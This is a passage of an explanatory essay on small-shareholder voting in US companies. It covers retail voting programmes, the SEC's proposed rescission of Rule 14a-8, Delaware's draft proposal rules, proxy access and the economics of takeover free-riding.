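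Critics answer that the programmes turn apathy into support for management. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, filed a proposal for ExxonMobil's May 2026 meeting on behalf of the city's police pension fund, asking the company to add options independent of the board. His office called the existing programme "robo-voting". *ExxonMobil's Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* (Wilson, 2026) reports the company's reply that more options would conflict with state law and the board's duties. The proposal received 23.5 percent of the votes cast. If enrolled shares made up about 4 percent of those votes and all counted against it, support among the other voters was only about 24.5 percent, so the programme did not decide the result.

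It could decide one if enrolment grew. Take a company like ExxonMobil, where retail investors who don't vote hold 30 percent of the shares, and assume that the other 70 percent are always voted. The table shows how much support a proposal that the board opposes would need among those regular voters to win a majority of the votes cast.

| Silent shares that enrol | Added votes for the board, as a share of the company | Support needed among regular voters |
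|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | just over 50% |
| One tenth | 3% | 52% |
| Half | 15% | 61% |
| All | 30% | 71% |

Kastiel and Nili worried that small investors help whoever controls the company when they don't vote. A voting menu whose only option is to side with the board helps the board even more, because an unvoted share doesn't count for either side.

A 2025 vote at Goldman Sachs shows why a board might want these votes. About a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for the bank's two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote (Hunter 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). If all those holders had sided with the board, opposition would have fallen to about a quarter of the votes.

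A second complaint is that an investor who gives a standing instruction agrees to the board's recommendations before she knows what they are. By March 1, 2026, more than 100,000 ExxonMobil shareholders had enrolled. On March 10 the board approved a plan to move the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, whose governor has said its law makes it harder to sue directors. Wilson points out that the enrolled shares would be voted for the move unless their owners stepped in. They could do so for free, but Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* predicts that many people who give a standing instruction will stop following meetings at all.

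A Florida police pension fund, the City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System, filed a proposed class action over the programme against ExxonMobil and its directors in October 2025. The fund alleges that the programme violates the federal proxy rules and entrenches the board, in breach of the directors' duty of loyalty, and it wants an injunction to stop it. The case moved from New Jersey to a federal court in Texas in August 2026, and by late October no court had ruled on the merits, according to Gunderson Dettmer.

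SEC staff answered part of the criticism in guidance issued on October 8, 2026, which is reproduced in Mayer Brown's *New CFIs On Standing Voting Instructions In Retail Voting Programs* (2026). A company does not have to offer any standing instruction other than to follow its board, but it may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. If it does, it should consider whether shareholders will get those recommendations free and early enough to override the vote. The guidance removes a federal obstacle to a program closer to Kastiel and Nili's menu, but the company whose directors face the vote still decides whether to offer one. It does not settle ExxonMobil's objection, which concerned state law.

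Shareholder groups want investors to have the choice even if the company doesn't agree. James McRitchie, an individual investor who campaigns on shareholder rights, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and wants investors to be able to set voting instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on pay. EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices* (2026) reports that the advocacy group As You Sow has asked the broker Robinhood to consider letting customers use independent voting services. A broker is better placed than the company to offer these options because it has less interest in how the vote turns out.

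The companies are right that nobody loses a right by enrolling and that some people want to support the board. Their claim to restore lost votes is weaker, because it assumes that absent shareholders would have voted as the board wished. About one in six retail votes cast on executive pay packages in 2025 opposed them. Participants in Vanguard's programme, who can choose among several voting policies, put 62 percent of their assets behind options other than following the board's recommendations. Neither group is a random sample of shareholders who don't vote, but their choices suggest that many non-voters would also depart from the board's recommendations if they could. Votes that automatically follow the board also don't help monitor directors, because they give directors no reason to behave better.

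### Was cost the obstacle?

ExxonMobil said in May 2026 that participation in its retail voting programme "remains limited (~3%)". Wilson gives the figure as a percentage of all outstanding shares, which would be about 7.5 percent of retail investors' shares. If none of the enrolled shares had been voted before, the programme would have reached a tenth of the unvoted shares. Few people had enrolled even though one choice covers every future meeting, but the programme was less than a year old, so enrolment may still grow.

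This result doesn't show that cost was never the obstacle, because the calculation from the previous section predicts much the same. If enrolling takes five minutes, worth $2.50 at $30 an hour, an investor who gains 1/75 of a cent per vote would need 18,750 votes to earn that back. Cutting the cost from $30 to $2.50 makes no difference to someone who stands to gain a fraction of a cent. The enrollment figures do count against the more hopeful view that many small investors want to vote and only lack the time, since anyone who valued the satisfaction of taking part at a few dollars should have enrolled.

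Low participation may have other explanations. Investors who dislike the board have no reason to join ExxonMobil's programme, but this cannot be the main explanation, because Vanguard's five policies attracted a similarly small proportion. Many people may never have noticed the invitation, which would fit behavioural apathy. Some evidence for this comes from Vanguard (2025), which in October 2025 expected participation to pass 10 percent among customers who hold participating funds directly with the company. These customers can choose a policy from the account they already use, though they may also be more engaged.

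The clearest gains came where someone else made the choice for investors. Nearly 80 sponsors of retirement plans, usually employers, take part in Vanguard's programme on behalf of more than a million plan members, about twice the number of investors who chose for themselves. This supports Kastiel and Nili's expectation that people mostly stay with whatever arrangement they are given, so a system with a default would transfer much of the voting power to whoever sets it.

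### An assembly chosen by lot

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have argued for a different approach, in which a fund asks a random sample of its investors to decide on behalf of the rest. The members of this investor assembly would hear from experts with opposing views, discuss the question and vote, and the fund would then vote as the assembly decided. The idea comes from the citizens' assemblies that some governments have used for questions such as abortion and climate policy.

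An assembly needs only a few people, rather than millions, to overcome their apathy, and it can pay them. Suppose 151 members each receive $2,000 for two weekends, and experts and organisers cost as much again. The total is about $600,000, or 60 cents per investor in a fund with a million investors. If all the investors spent an hour on the question instead, their time would be worth $30 million at $30 an hour.

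Each member would also have a real chance of casting the deciding vote, about one in 30 in an assembly of 151 if support could fall anywhere between 40 and 60 percent. But an investor with $10,000 spread equally over 500 companies has only 40 cents at stake in a billion-dollar question at one of them, so she would not read the papers even if the decision were hers alone. The payment, a selective incentive in Olson's sense, makes it worth her time. Members who meet face to face also have to explain themselves to one another, which discourages them from coming unprepared.

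Many people invited to an assembly will decline, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics or finance. Even a random group of 151 can differ from the full membership by about 8 percentage points, which matters when opinion is close. The organisers choose the experts and word the questions, so they become agents who need monitoring too. An assembly that gives each member one vote also treats someone with $1,000 the same as someone with $1 million, whereas shareholders normally vote in proportion to what they own.

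Above all, an assembly cannot meet for every item on thousands of ballots. It could decide how a fund should generally vote on executive pay, but it would not discover that a particular chief executive buys supplies from his brother at twice the market price.

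## What can a small shareholder put to a vote, and who pays for it?

In the United States, a small shareholder can put her own question on the ballot, whereas voting policies and investor assemblies only settle how to vote on questions others have put there. The SEC's Rule 14a-8, which dates from 1942, requires a listed company to include an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement and on its proxy card, the form shareholders use to vote. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that the proponent (the shareholder who files the proposal) does not have to prepare or distribute her own materials.

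The rule spreads the cost over all the shareholders. Suppose a proposal costs the $50 billion company from the earlier examples $100,000 in printing, legal advice and managers' time. That is 2 cents for an owner of 100 of its 500 million shares. A proponent with 100 shares pays the same 2 cents but also spends her own time, which isn't worth it if she only wants to make money. Twenty hours at $30 an hour come to $600, and since she owns one five-millionth of the company, her proposal would have to add $3 billion to its value for her to break even.

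Most filers therefore either want something besides a higher share price or own enough stock to care about the price. They include public pension funds, unions, religious investors, advocacy groups such as As You Sow, and a few individuals, like McRitchie, who have made a vocation of filing. Many of these organisations already employ staff for another purpose, so a proposal adds little expense, much like the lobbying that Olson called a by-product.

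Cheap filing creates the opposite problem to apathy. A shareholder who pays 2 cents of a proposal's $100,000 cost has little reason to ask whether it is worth that much to the other owners. The rule's eligibility tests and exclusions are meant to keep proposals that aren't worth their cost off the ballot.

### Who may file, and about what?

To submit a proposal, a shareholder must have owned at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) set these thresholds and barred shareholders from pooling their shares to meet them. Each person may submit one proposal per meeting, of at most 500 words. A proposal that failed before can return only if it won at least 5 percent support after one vote, 15 percent after two or 25 percent after three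 or more.

A company may leave out an eligible shareholder's proposal on any of 13 grounds, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026), and it bears the burden of showing that one applies. They fall into three groups:

- **Legal defects.** State law does not let shareholders decide the matter, the proposal would break a law or the proxy rules, or the company has no power to carry it out.
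- **Subject matter.** The proposal pursues a personal grievance, has little to do with the company's business, concerns its ordinary business, interferes with an election of directors, or asks for a specific dividend.
- **Redundancy.** The proposal conflicts with one from management, duplicates another shareholder's, asks for something the company has already done, or failed too badly last time.

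Companies and proponents argue most about whether a proposal concerns ordinary business. A company could probably exclude a proposal that it stop buying supplies from the chief executive's brother, because choosing suppliers is a routine management task. A request that independent directors approve all purchases from executives' relatives would be more likely to reach a vote.

Most proposals are only requests. State law generally leaves the running of the company to the board, so a proposal that orders the directors to act risks exclusion, while one worded as a request usually does not. The law firm Fenwick notes that lawyers have long assumed non-binding proposals are proper in Delaware, although the state's corporate statute does not expressly provide for them. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has questioned that assumption.

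### What does a proposal achieve if it cannot bind the board?

Directors can reject a non-binding proposal even if it wins a majority vote. They may still choose to comply, since the same shareholders vote on their seats. According to Mayer Brown's *Shareholder Proposals, The Delaware Way* (2026), supporters of the rule point out that majority voting for directors and independent board chairs began as non-binding proposals.

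Many proponents settle before the vote, withdrawing their proposal after the company agrees to publish a report or change a policy. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026), the SEC reads the persistently high withdrawal rate as a sign that proponents often file to bargain. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell from a withdrawal whether other shareholders gain. A board facing a $100,000 bill for opposing a proposal might publish a useless report for $40,000, or it might adopt a good idea it had overlooked.

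Withdrawals also make the vote counts hard to interpret. If boards accept requests they find reasonable or expect to lose a vote on, the proposals that reach the ballot are disproportionately unpopular. The low pass rate then understates what the rule achieves.

The table gives figures from A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). The first two numbers for 2025 are calculated from the percentages the firm reports.

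| Shareholder proposals | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | about 774 | 627 |
| Put to a vote | about 464 | 398 |
| Social proposals submitted | 209 | 141 |
| Environmental proposals submitted | 110 | 75 |

Corporate governance proposals rose about 21 percent over the same period. The 229 proposals from 2026 that never came to a vote include both withdrawals and exclusions, so that total is not a count of settlements.

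### What happened when the SEC's staff stopped refereeing?

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter. The proponent could reply in writing, and both sides generally treated the staff's answer as final. In November 2025 the staff announced that it would stop judging most of these requests for the 2026 season, citing limited resources and existing guidance. If a company stated that it had a basis for exclusion, the staff would reply that it had no objection. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, asked the SEC to reverse the policy in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026).

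On August 14, 2026, the SEC's staff stopped responding altogether to companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). A company must still notify the SEC and the proponent before it leaves a proposal out, but a proponent who disagrees now has to persuade the company or sue.

Proponents filed six lawsuits over exclusions in the 2026 season, after about fifty years with almost none. Three settled, two went essentially the companies' way, though one of these is still pending, and a proponent won the other. In one of the settled cases, New York pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a request for workforce diversity data, and the company agreed to put the proposal on the ballot. Atkins likened the staff's withdrawal to "removing the training wheels from the shareholder proposal bicycle" and said it had not led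 to disaster.

A&O Shearman likewise found no sign that companies had become unusually aggressive. But proponents may have filed less to avoid exclusion, and the firm suggests that many thought the risk too high for social and environmental proposals and turned to governance instead. Social and environmental filings had already been falling for several years, so the change in procedure cannot explain the whole decline. Still, the change shifts part of the cost back to the proponent, and a pension fund with its own lawyers can afford that far more easily than someone with $2,000 of stock.

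### Why does the SEC want to abolish the rule?

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 entirely, mainly because it now holds that it has no authority to decide which questions shareholders may put to a vote. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how companies and others solicit proxies, but the agency argues that the choice of questions belongs to state law. It answers the objection that the rule has stood for more than eighty years by saying that "agencies may not add to their powers by adverse possession" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026).

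The SEC originally justified the rule as a form of disclosure. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it adopted the rule in 1942 because it thought a company's proxy materials would mislead shareholders if they left out proposals that management knew were coming. On this view, the rule informs shareholders about what will happen at the meeting and creates no new right to vote. The argument is stronger for a duty to mention a proposal than for a list of 13 permitted exclusions, which looks more like a federal code of proper subjects. A&O Shearman expects a court's answer to depend on how much latitude the court gives an agency charged with protecting investors.

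The SEC also gives policy reasons. It argues that proposals in 1942 were few, cost companies little and generally had management's support, whereas now they are more numerous, take up managers' time and legal fees, and rarely win a majority. It says the rule draws the agency into questions of state law and has discouraged states from writing their own rules. It also says shareholders can use social media or run their own campaigns, which are cheaper now that they can post documents online.

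The best argument against shareholder proposals is their cost, because the other owners pay for proposals that most of them reject. The number of proposals is a weaker argument than it was, since submissions fell by 19 percent in 2026. The argument that proposals fail when put to a vote leaves out what proponents obtain by withdrawing them.

Investors who oppose rescinding Rule 14a-8 say this would remove a cheap way to warn boards early. At a briefing in July 2026, two state treasurers and several shareholder advocates also predicted more lawsuits and a shift of power to management, according to *Investors Mobilize to Defend Rule 14a-8* (2026). Commenters gave the SEC the same warning about lawsuits, Corso (2026) reports in *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, supports rescission. Malinconico, writing for the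 Chamber, says it would end the swings in interpretation that come with each new administration.

The comment period on the SEC's proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8 closed on November 20, 2026. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), adoption is likely because all the sitting commissioners are Republican appointees, and rescission may lead to lawsuits. The existing rule still governs the 2027 proxy season.

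### Who votes the shares of people who say nothing?

Without Rule 14a-8, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting if state law and the company's bylaws allowed it, but she would normally have to send out her own proxy materials. The SEC's plan would also change Rule 14a-4, making such a campaign harder to win.

That rule governs discretionary authority, a company's power to vote the proxies it receives on matters its card does not list. At present, a company loses this power over an omitted proposal if the proponent gives timely notice and solicits holders of enough shares to pass it. The company may then feel compelled to list the proposal. Under the amendment, it could leave the proposal off and vote the proxies anyway. It would have to describe the proposal briefly in its proxy statement, disclose how it intends to vote, refer to these disclosures on the card, and add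 a box shareholders can tick to withhold their shares.

Suppose holders of 1,000 shares vote. Owners of 400 return the proponent's card, with 300 shares for the proposal and 100 against. Owners of the other 600 return the company's card, which omits the proposal. If the proposal needs a majority of the votes cast on it, it passes under the current rule by 300 to 100. Under the amendment, the company could cast those 600 votes against it, and the proposal would lose unless owners of more than 400 of those shares ticked the box to prevent this.

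The present outcome is also flawed, because 300 of 1,000 shares are enough to pass the proposal. The SEC also says that the box would give each shareholder a choice she lacks today. But someone who does not read the proxy statement will seldom tick it, so the change would have the same effect as a standing instruction to vote with the board. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists reversing the default as an alternative, so that the shares of someone who ticked nothing would not be counted.

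### Delaware's replacement would exclude most small holders

If the SEC rescinds the rule, state law will matter much more, and Delaware law barely addresses non-binding proposals. On November 9, 2026, the Corporation Law Council of the state's bar association published a draft statute to fill the gap. Under the council's *White Paper on Stockholder Proposals* (2026), shareholders could submit up to three non-binding proposals a year to companies worth $100 billion or more, two to those worth at least $50 billion, one to those worth at least $30 billion, and none to smaller companies.

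Under the draft, a proponent would need to have held $250,000 of stock for a year, ten times the highest current threshold, or $1 million together with up to nine other shareholders. If more proposals qualified than the cap allows, those whose backers owned the most stock would go on the ballot. The draft drops the ordinary-business exclusion because the cap already limits the burden and the drafters did not want the SEC's disputes over the exclusion to pass to the courts.

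This directly addresses proponents who spend other people's money, but it excludes most individuals. A holder of $10,000 could take part only if nine others brought $990,000. She also could not pay for her own campaign on a non-binding proposal, because the draft bars any such proposal that falls outside the cap. Mayer Brown reports that the law professor Stephen Bainbridge objects from the opposite side. He calls the draft "Rule 14a-8 with a Delaware accent" and thinks it departs from the state's tradition of leaving power with the board.

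### Why has almost nobody used proxy access?

Proxy access is the right of shareholders to put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 14a-11, which gave this right to investors who had held at least 3 percent of a company for three years. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the Chamber of Commerce challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2011. Writing for the court, Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2011) faulted the SEC for not adequately assessing the rule's economic effects. The court also worried that union and public pension funds might use the rule to bargain for their own aims, and the SEC now raises a similar concern about Rule 14a-8.

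Proxy access survived through shareholder proposals. The SEC had also amended Rule 14a-8 to let shareholders propose it one company at a time, as Posner describes in *Changes to Rule 14a-8 (and related rules) Allowing Shareholder Proposals*. In 2014 New York City's comptroller filed such proposals at 75 companies, and within a few years most of the S&P 500 had adopted a proxy access bylaw. A typical bylaw lets up to 20 holders who together have owned 3 percent of the shares for three years nominate a fifth of the board.

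Shareholders have hardly used proxy access bylaws, which let them put their own director candidates on the company's ballot. In 2016 the fund manager GAMCO tried to use one to nominate a director at the utility National Fuel Gas. The company refused because its bylaw excluded investors who had sought to influence control, and GAMCO withdrew its candidate.

In a $50 billion company, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, so twenty holders would need an average of $75 million each. The largest index fund managers own that much but seldom want to nominate directors. Hedge funds do want to, but they have rarely held their shares for three years and often want more influence than the bylaws permit. They have also had a better option since 2022, when SEC rules began requiring both sides in a contested election to list all the candidates on their proxy cards.

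Proxy access saves the nominating group some printing and postage, which is a small part of what a contest costs. The group's members must still find one another, agree on a candidate and persuade the other owners. Distributing proxy materials can be cheap even without the company's help. Jones Day reports that the AFL-CIO, a union federation, spent $15,000 soliciting votes for five of its own proposals at Warrior Met Coal in 2024. That is a small sum for a union federation but more than the whole stake of someone with $10,000 in shares. Rule 14a-8 matters to such a shareholder because she can use it alone, with a few thousand dollars of stock and a proposal of up to 500 words.

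## Why can a takeover bidder not simply buy out the passive owners?

Someone who wants a company better run can buy its shares instead of soliciting votes. Owning more than half of them lets the buyer elect the board without persuading other shareholders to vote. The law professor Henry Manne argued in 1965 that this protects even passive shareholders. A badly run company has a low share price, so a more capable outsider can buy it cheaply, replace the managers and keep the rise in value. In Olson's terms, the outsider increases his fraction of the gain until it justifies paying the whole cost himself. In their research survey *Takeovers*, Burkart and Panunzi (2006) add that, on this argument, the threat of a bid should also discipline managers whose companies never receive one.

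Fifteen years later, in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1980), Grossman and Hart rejected the argument. They showed that a badly run company with many small owners can still be safe from a takeover, because the owners will not sell at a price that leaves the bidder a profit.

### Why a small holder refuses a good price

Suppose a company is worth $100 million under its present managers and has a million shares, each worth $100. A bidder could make it worth $130 million. The bid would cost him $5 million, including fees for lawyers and banks, so the takeover would create a net gain of $25 million. He makes a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares at a stated price. He will pay $110 a share, but only if owners sell him more than half of the shares.

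A shareholder with 100 shares knows that her shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bidder gets the half he needs. The table shows what each of her shares is then worth to her.

| Her choice | If the bid succeeds | If the bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at $110 | $110 | $100 |
| Keep the share | $130 | $100 |

If a company has a million shares worth $100 each, a bidder who could raise their value to $130 might offer $110. An owner with too few shares to affect the outcome has no reason to accept. If the bid fails, her choice makes no difference. If it succeeds, she is $20 a share better off for having kept her shares. She therefore keeps them, and since the other owners reason the same way, the bid fails and everyone is left with shares worth $100. The same happens at any price below $130. At $130 she is willing to sell, but then the bidder pays $130 million for a company worth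 $130 million and loses the $5 million he spent on the bid. A better plan does not help him, because if he could make the company worth $300 million, the owners would hold out for $300 a share.

This free-riding has a different cause from the shareholder's failure to vote, which came from the time it takes to learn about a question. Refusing an offer takes no time, and the better she understands the bidder's plan, the more reason she has to refuse.

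The result is less clear-cut if the bidder promises to buy all shares offered, even if he ends up without control. If everyone expected such a bid to fail, each owner would want to sell, because $110 is more than the $100 her share would be worth afterwards. Amihud, Kahan and Sundaram (2003), in *The Foundations of Freezeout Laws in Takeovers*, therefore note that neither success nor failure can be certain for such a bid.

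### Letting the bidder keep part of the gain

Grossman and Hart's own remedy was dilution, in which the owners write into the charter that a successful bidder may divert part of the company's value to himself, for example by selling one of its warehouses cheaply to another firm he owns. A share kept after the takeover is then worth less than $130, so owners will sell for less. If the bidder may divert $5 million, a kept share is worth $125. He can buy the whole company for $125 million and just recover his costs, so he would not bid if he could divert any less.

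| Value he may divert | Price at which owners sell | His result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $130 | loss of $5 million |
| $5 million | $125 | nothing |
| $20 million | $110 | gain of $15 million |
| $30 million or more | $100 | gain of $25 million |

If a bidder can divert value from shareholders who keep their shares, the threat may be enough to make everyone sell, and he then never has to divert anything. In Grossman and Hart's model, the company is worth most under its existing managers when a bidder may divert everything, because those managers then have the most to fear from running it badly.

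The last row assumes that nobody may bid less than the company is worth under its present managers. Without that floor, owners who expect a bid to succeed might sell at almost any price to avoid being left with diluted shares. Amihud and colleagues doubt that a court could enforce the floor, since it would have to know what the managers' plans are worth. They also point out that American law forbids the diversion itself because it breaches the duty of loyalty that a controlling owner owes the others.

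Even with the floor, a bad bidder can sometimes win. Suppose the company would be worth only $90 million under his control, and he can divert all of it to himself. He offers $100 a share for exactly half the shares and says that if owners offer more, he will buy the same proportion from each. An owner who refuses while the others accept is left with nothing, so everyone accepts. He pays $50 million for the shares and $5 million for the bid, then takes the $90 million, making a $35 million profit even though the takeover destroys $10 million of value.

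Debt has much the same effect as dilution and is legal. If the bidder can arrange for the company to borrow $20 million and receive the money himself, the company's shares will be worth $110 million after the takeover instead of $130 million, so the owners will sell for $110 million.

### A stake bought beforehand

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1986 that a bidder can also profit from shares he already owns. He earns nothing on the shares he buys in the tender offer, because he pays the full $130 for each, but he gains $30 on each one he bought earlier at $100. To cover his $5 million in costs, he needs 166,667 of those earlier shares, or a sixth of the company. With a fifth, he would gain $6 million, or $1 million after costs.

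A bidder will struggle to buy a sixth of a company at the old price, because he must disclose his holding soon after he passes 5 percent, and other investors then guess what he is planning. If he has 5 percent when the price jumps to $115, he has earned only $1.5 million and makes only $15 on each further share, so he would need another 23 percent to cover his costs. Laxer disclosure rules would therefore bring more bids, at the expense of people who sell too early. If the bidder could buy the whole sixth at $100, the $5 million that pays for the bid would come entirely from those who sold to him.

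Bidders often own shares in the target before they make an offer. *The Toehold Effect in Corporate Takeovers* (Hamaguchi, Hirota and colleagues, 2008) cites a count of 1,353 American tender offers between 1971 and 1990. More than half the bidders already held shares, and the average stake across all the offers was 14.6 percent.

### Forcing out the owners who refuse

A squeeze-out, which American lawyers usually call a freeze-out, lets a bidder who has gained control force the remaining owners to sell him their shares. If he must pay them the same price as in the tender offer, they gain nothing by holding out. If he offers $101 a share, the woman with 100 shares gets that price whether she accepts or refuses, as long as the bid succeeds. This removes the free-riding, and the bidder gains $24 million after costs, although the owners now get only $1 of the $30 improvement in each share.

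The price of the forced sale matters. In the two-tier offers of the 1980s, the bidder paid a high price for the shares he needed and a lower one to the owners he forced out afterwards. Suppose a bidder would reduce our company's value to $96 million. He offers $105 a share for half the shares and announces that he will then take the rest at $75. If everyone accepts, he buys half of each owner's shares at each price, and each owner gets an average of $90 a share. An owner who alone refuses gets $75 for every share. So everyone accepts, and the owners receive $90 million for a company that was worth $100 million. The bidder makes $1 million after costs.

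Burkart and Panunzi trace both this pressure to sell and the refusal of good offers to owners comparing the offer with what a kept share would be worth after a successful bid, rather than with the $100 it is worth today. Bebchuk and Hart therefore proposed that a bid should go through if and only if a majority of shareholders vote for it. An owner could then vote against a bid she thinks is too low without risking a worse price for her share.

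### What if an owner's shares can decide the bid?

The argument so far assumes that no owner is pivotal. Bagnoli and Lipman (1985), in *Successful Takeovers without Exclusion*, objected that some owner must be pivotal whenever the number of owners is finite. If a bid succeeds with exactly as many shares as it needs, each seller could have stopped it by keeping one more share.

The bidder can offer to buy only if every owner sells, so that any one of them can block the bid. If shares are worth $100 and he offers $101, an owner who refuses keeps a $100 share, so she does better to sell. In theory, he can buy the whole company this way for barely more than its old value, without dilution or a squeeze-out. But a single owner who has died, moved house or thrown the letter away would defeat the bid. Most retail shares go unvoted, so a bid that needs an answer from each of a million owners is very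 unlikely to succeed.

Bagnoli and Lipman also studied a bidder who buys whatever he is offered. Suppose three people each own a third of our company, and two of them must sell for a bid of $110 to succeed. Each sells with the same probability g. Someone who keeps her shares gets $130 if both of the others sell and $100 otherwise, an average of 100 + 30g² dollars. She is indifferent between keeping and selling when this average equals $110, so g is about 58 percent, and the bid succeeds about 62 percent of the time.

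They found that the bidder's expected gain is proportional to the chance that exactly enough owners sell. If K of N owners with equal stakes must sell, his expected gain on our company is K/N × $30 million × that chance. The table applies this formula to the best price he can offer.

| Equal owners | Owners who must sell | Chance that the bid succeeds | Expected gain before the $5 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
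| 3 | 2 | 74% | $8.9 million |
| 7 | 4 | 65% | $5.0 million |
| 101 | 51 | 54% | $1.2 million |
| 1,000,001 | 500,001 | 50% | $12,000 |

Bagnoli and Lipman concluded that a model with infinitely many owners is a poor guide to a company with a large number of them, because under some conditions neither the chance of success nor the profit falls to zero. In the table, the chance of success does stay above zero, but the bidder's gain shrinks as the same $100 million company is split among more owners, until it would not cover the postage. Grossman and Hart's conclusion therefore still holds for a listed company, since nobody would spend $5 million on such a bid.

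In Bengt Holmström and Barry Nalebuff's model (1992), each owner can sell some of her shares and keep the rest. Suppose ten people own 100,000 shares each, the bid is $101 a share, and half the shares are enough for control. If each sells 50,000, the bid just succeeds, and the shares they keep are worth $130 each. An owner who sold one share fewer would defeat the bid and lose nearly $30 on every share she had kept, while an owner who sold one more would give up $29. So no owner gains by changing how many she sells, and the bidder earns $9.5 million after costs. For unequal holdings, they singled out the solution in which everyone keeps the same number of shares. Owners of 40, 30 and 30 percent would each keep a sixth of the company, so the largest would sell 23 percent of the company and the others 13 percent each, another example of Olson's exploitation of the great by the small.

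The argument suits a company with ten owners who know one another's holdings. With a million owners, each would have to believe that the bid depends on her selling exactly half her shares, and that belief would be false if a few thousand owners forgot to reply.

### Tender offers in the laboratory

Experiments show how people respond to such offers when the improved value is known. Kale and Noe's *Unconditional and Conditional Takeover Offers* (1997) found that groups of 28 to 40 people sold about as often as the equal-probability solution predicts when the bidder promised to buy every share offered. Results for smaller groups and conditional offers were mixed. Cadsby and Maynes's *Corporate Takeovers in the Laboratory When Shareholders Own More Than One Share* (1998) tested shareholders who could sell part of their holdings. The number of shares sold fluctuated around the number needed instead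 of settling on it, and people with unequal holdings tended to sell the same proportion of their shares, contrary to Holmström and Nalebuff's solution. Higher bids brought in more shares, although in theory they should have made no difference.

These groups were too small to test Grossman and Hart's model, in which no owner's choice can decide whether a bid succeeds. Hamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with 420 students at Osaka University. Each group had one bidder and 20 owners with one share each, and played 20 rounds. The shares were worth nothing at first, and a successful bid raised them to a value between 0 and 200 points that changed from round to round. The bidder named a price, and each owner accepted or refused. A bid needed ten acceptances to succeed, but for each owner's payment, success depended only on how many of the other owners had accepted, so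 her own choice could not affect it. The instructions referred to commodities rather than takeovers so that the students' opinions about takeovers would not influence their choices.

In half the sessions, the bidder started with 5 of 25 shares and needed only 8 more. The owners knew the improved value in some sessions, and in others only the bidder did.

| Sessions | Owners who sold | Bids that succeeded |
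|---|---|---|
| Value known to all, no stake | 40.5% | 28% |
| Value known to all, 20% stake | 57.8% | 73% |
| Value known to bidder only, no stake | 39.7% | 21% |
| Value known to bidder only, 20% stake | 44.5% | 67% |

Free-riding was common but far from universal. Theory predicts that nobody sells to a bidder without a stake, but about 40 percent did. Some may have sold in the hope that others would too, or because they misjudged the offer. An earlier paper by the same team, Hirota, Saijo and colleagues (2000), *Does the Free-rider Problem Occur in Corporate Takeovers?*, reported success rates of 20 percent without a stake and 71 percent with one, probably from some of the same sessions.

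Bidders who already held a stake could afford to offer more, as Shleifer and Vishny had argued, and where everyone knew the value, the average bid rose from 91 to 111 points. A stake also reduces the number of shares still to be bought. If each of 20 owners sells with a probability of 40 percent, the chance of getting at least ten shares is about 24 percent, and the chance of getting at least eight is about 58 percent. Hamaguchi and colleagues saw this second effect most clearly when the improvement was small and only the bidder knew its size. Owners sold no more often to a bidder with a stake, but the bidder's success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent.

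In a large company this second effect would be stronger, because the proportion of owners who sell would vary less by chance. If 40 percent of a million small owners sold, a bidder who owned no shares would fall short of half. A bidder who already had 20 percent would need only 37.5 percent of the remaining shares, and would get them. People with much more money at stake may not sell as readily as students playing for about $32.

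### How American law deals with holdouts

American law lets a bidder squeeze out the remaining owners once he holds a majority, which Amihud and colleagues regard as a sound answer to free-riding. The bidder usually offers to buy all the shares, on condition that owners sell at least a majority. He announces at the outset that he will then merge the company into one he owns, which converts every remaining share into a right to the offer price. All 13 tender offers by outside bidders between January and May 2002 took this form. Most states let a majority approve such a merger, though Texas and Alaska require two thirds. The European Union's takeover directive sets the squeeze-out threshold at 90 percent and lets member states raise it to 95 percent in some cases.

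An owner who refuses has two legal protections:

- **Appraisal.** She can ask a court to set a fair value for her shares, but the court leaves out any gain that comes from the merger. She has little reason to expect more than a bid that already exceeds the old price, and owners hardly ever ask.
- **Fiduciary suits.** She can sue the bidder for breach of duty, but the suit has little chance if the squeeze-out pays the same as the tender offer, particularly when the old board agreed the terms.

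Together, the rules give a holdout the higher of the bid price and the pre-bid price. If holdouts were guaranteed only the bid price, a bid of $90 might succeed simply because everyone expected it to. Amihud and colleagues prove that when holdouts get the higher of the two, a single bidder wins if and only if the improvement exceeds his costs.

That floor also protects owners against two-tier offers, but an owner of 100 shares forced out at $75 would have to pay a lawyer to recover $2,500. Poison pills and fair-price rules, which require a bidder to pay all owners equally, gave stronger protection. By 2003 they had ended two-tier offers in hostile bids.

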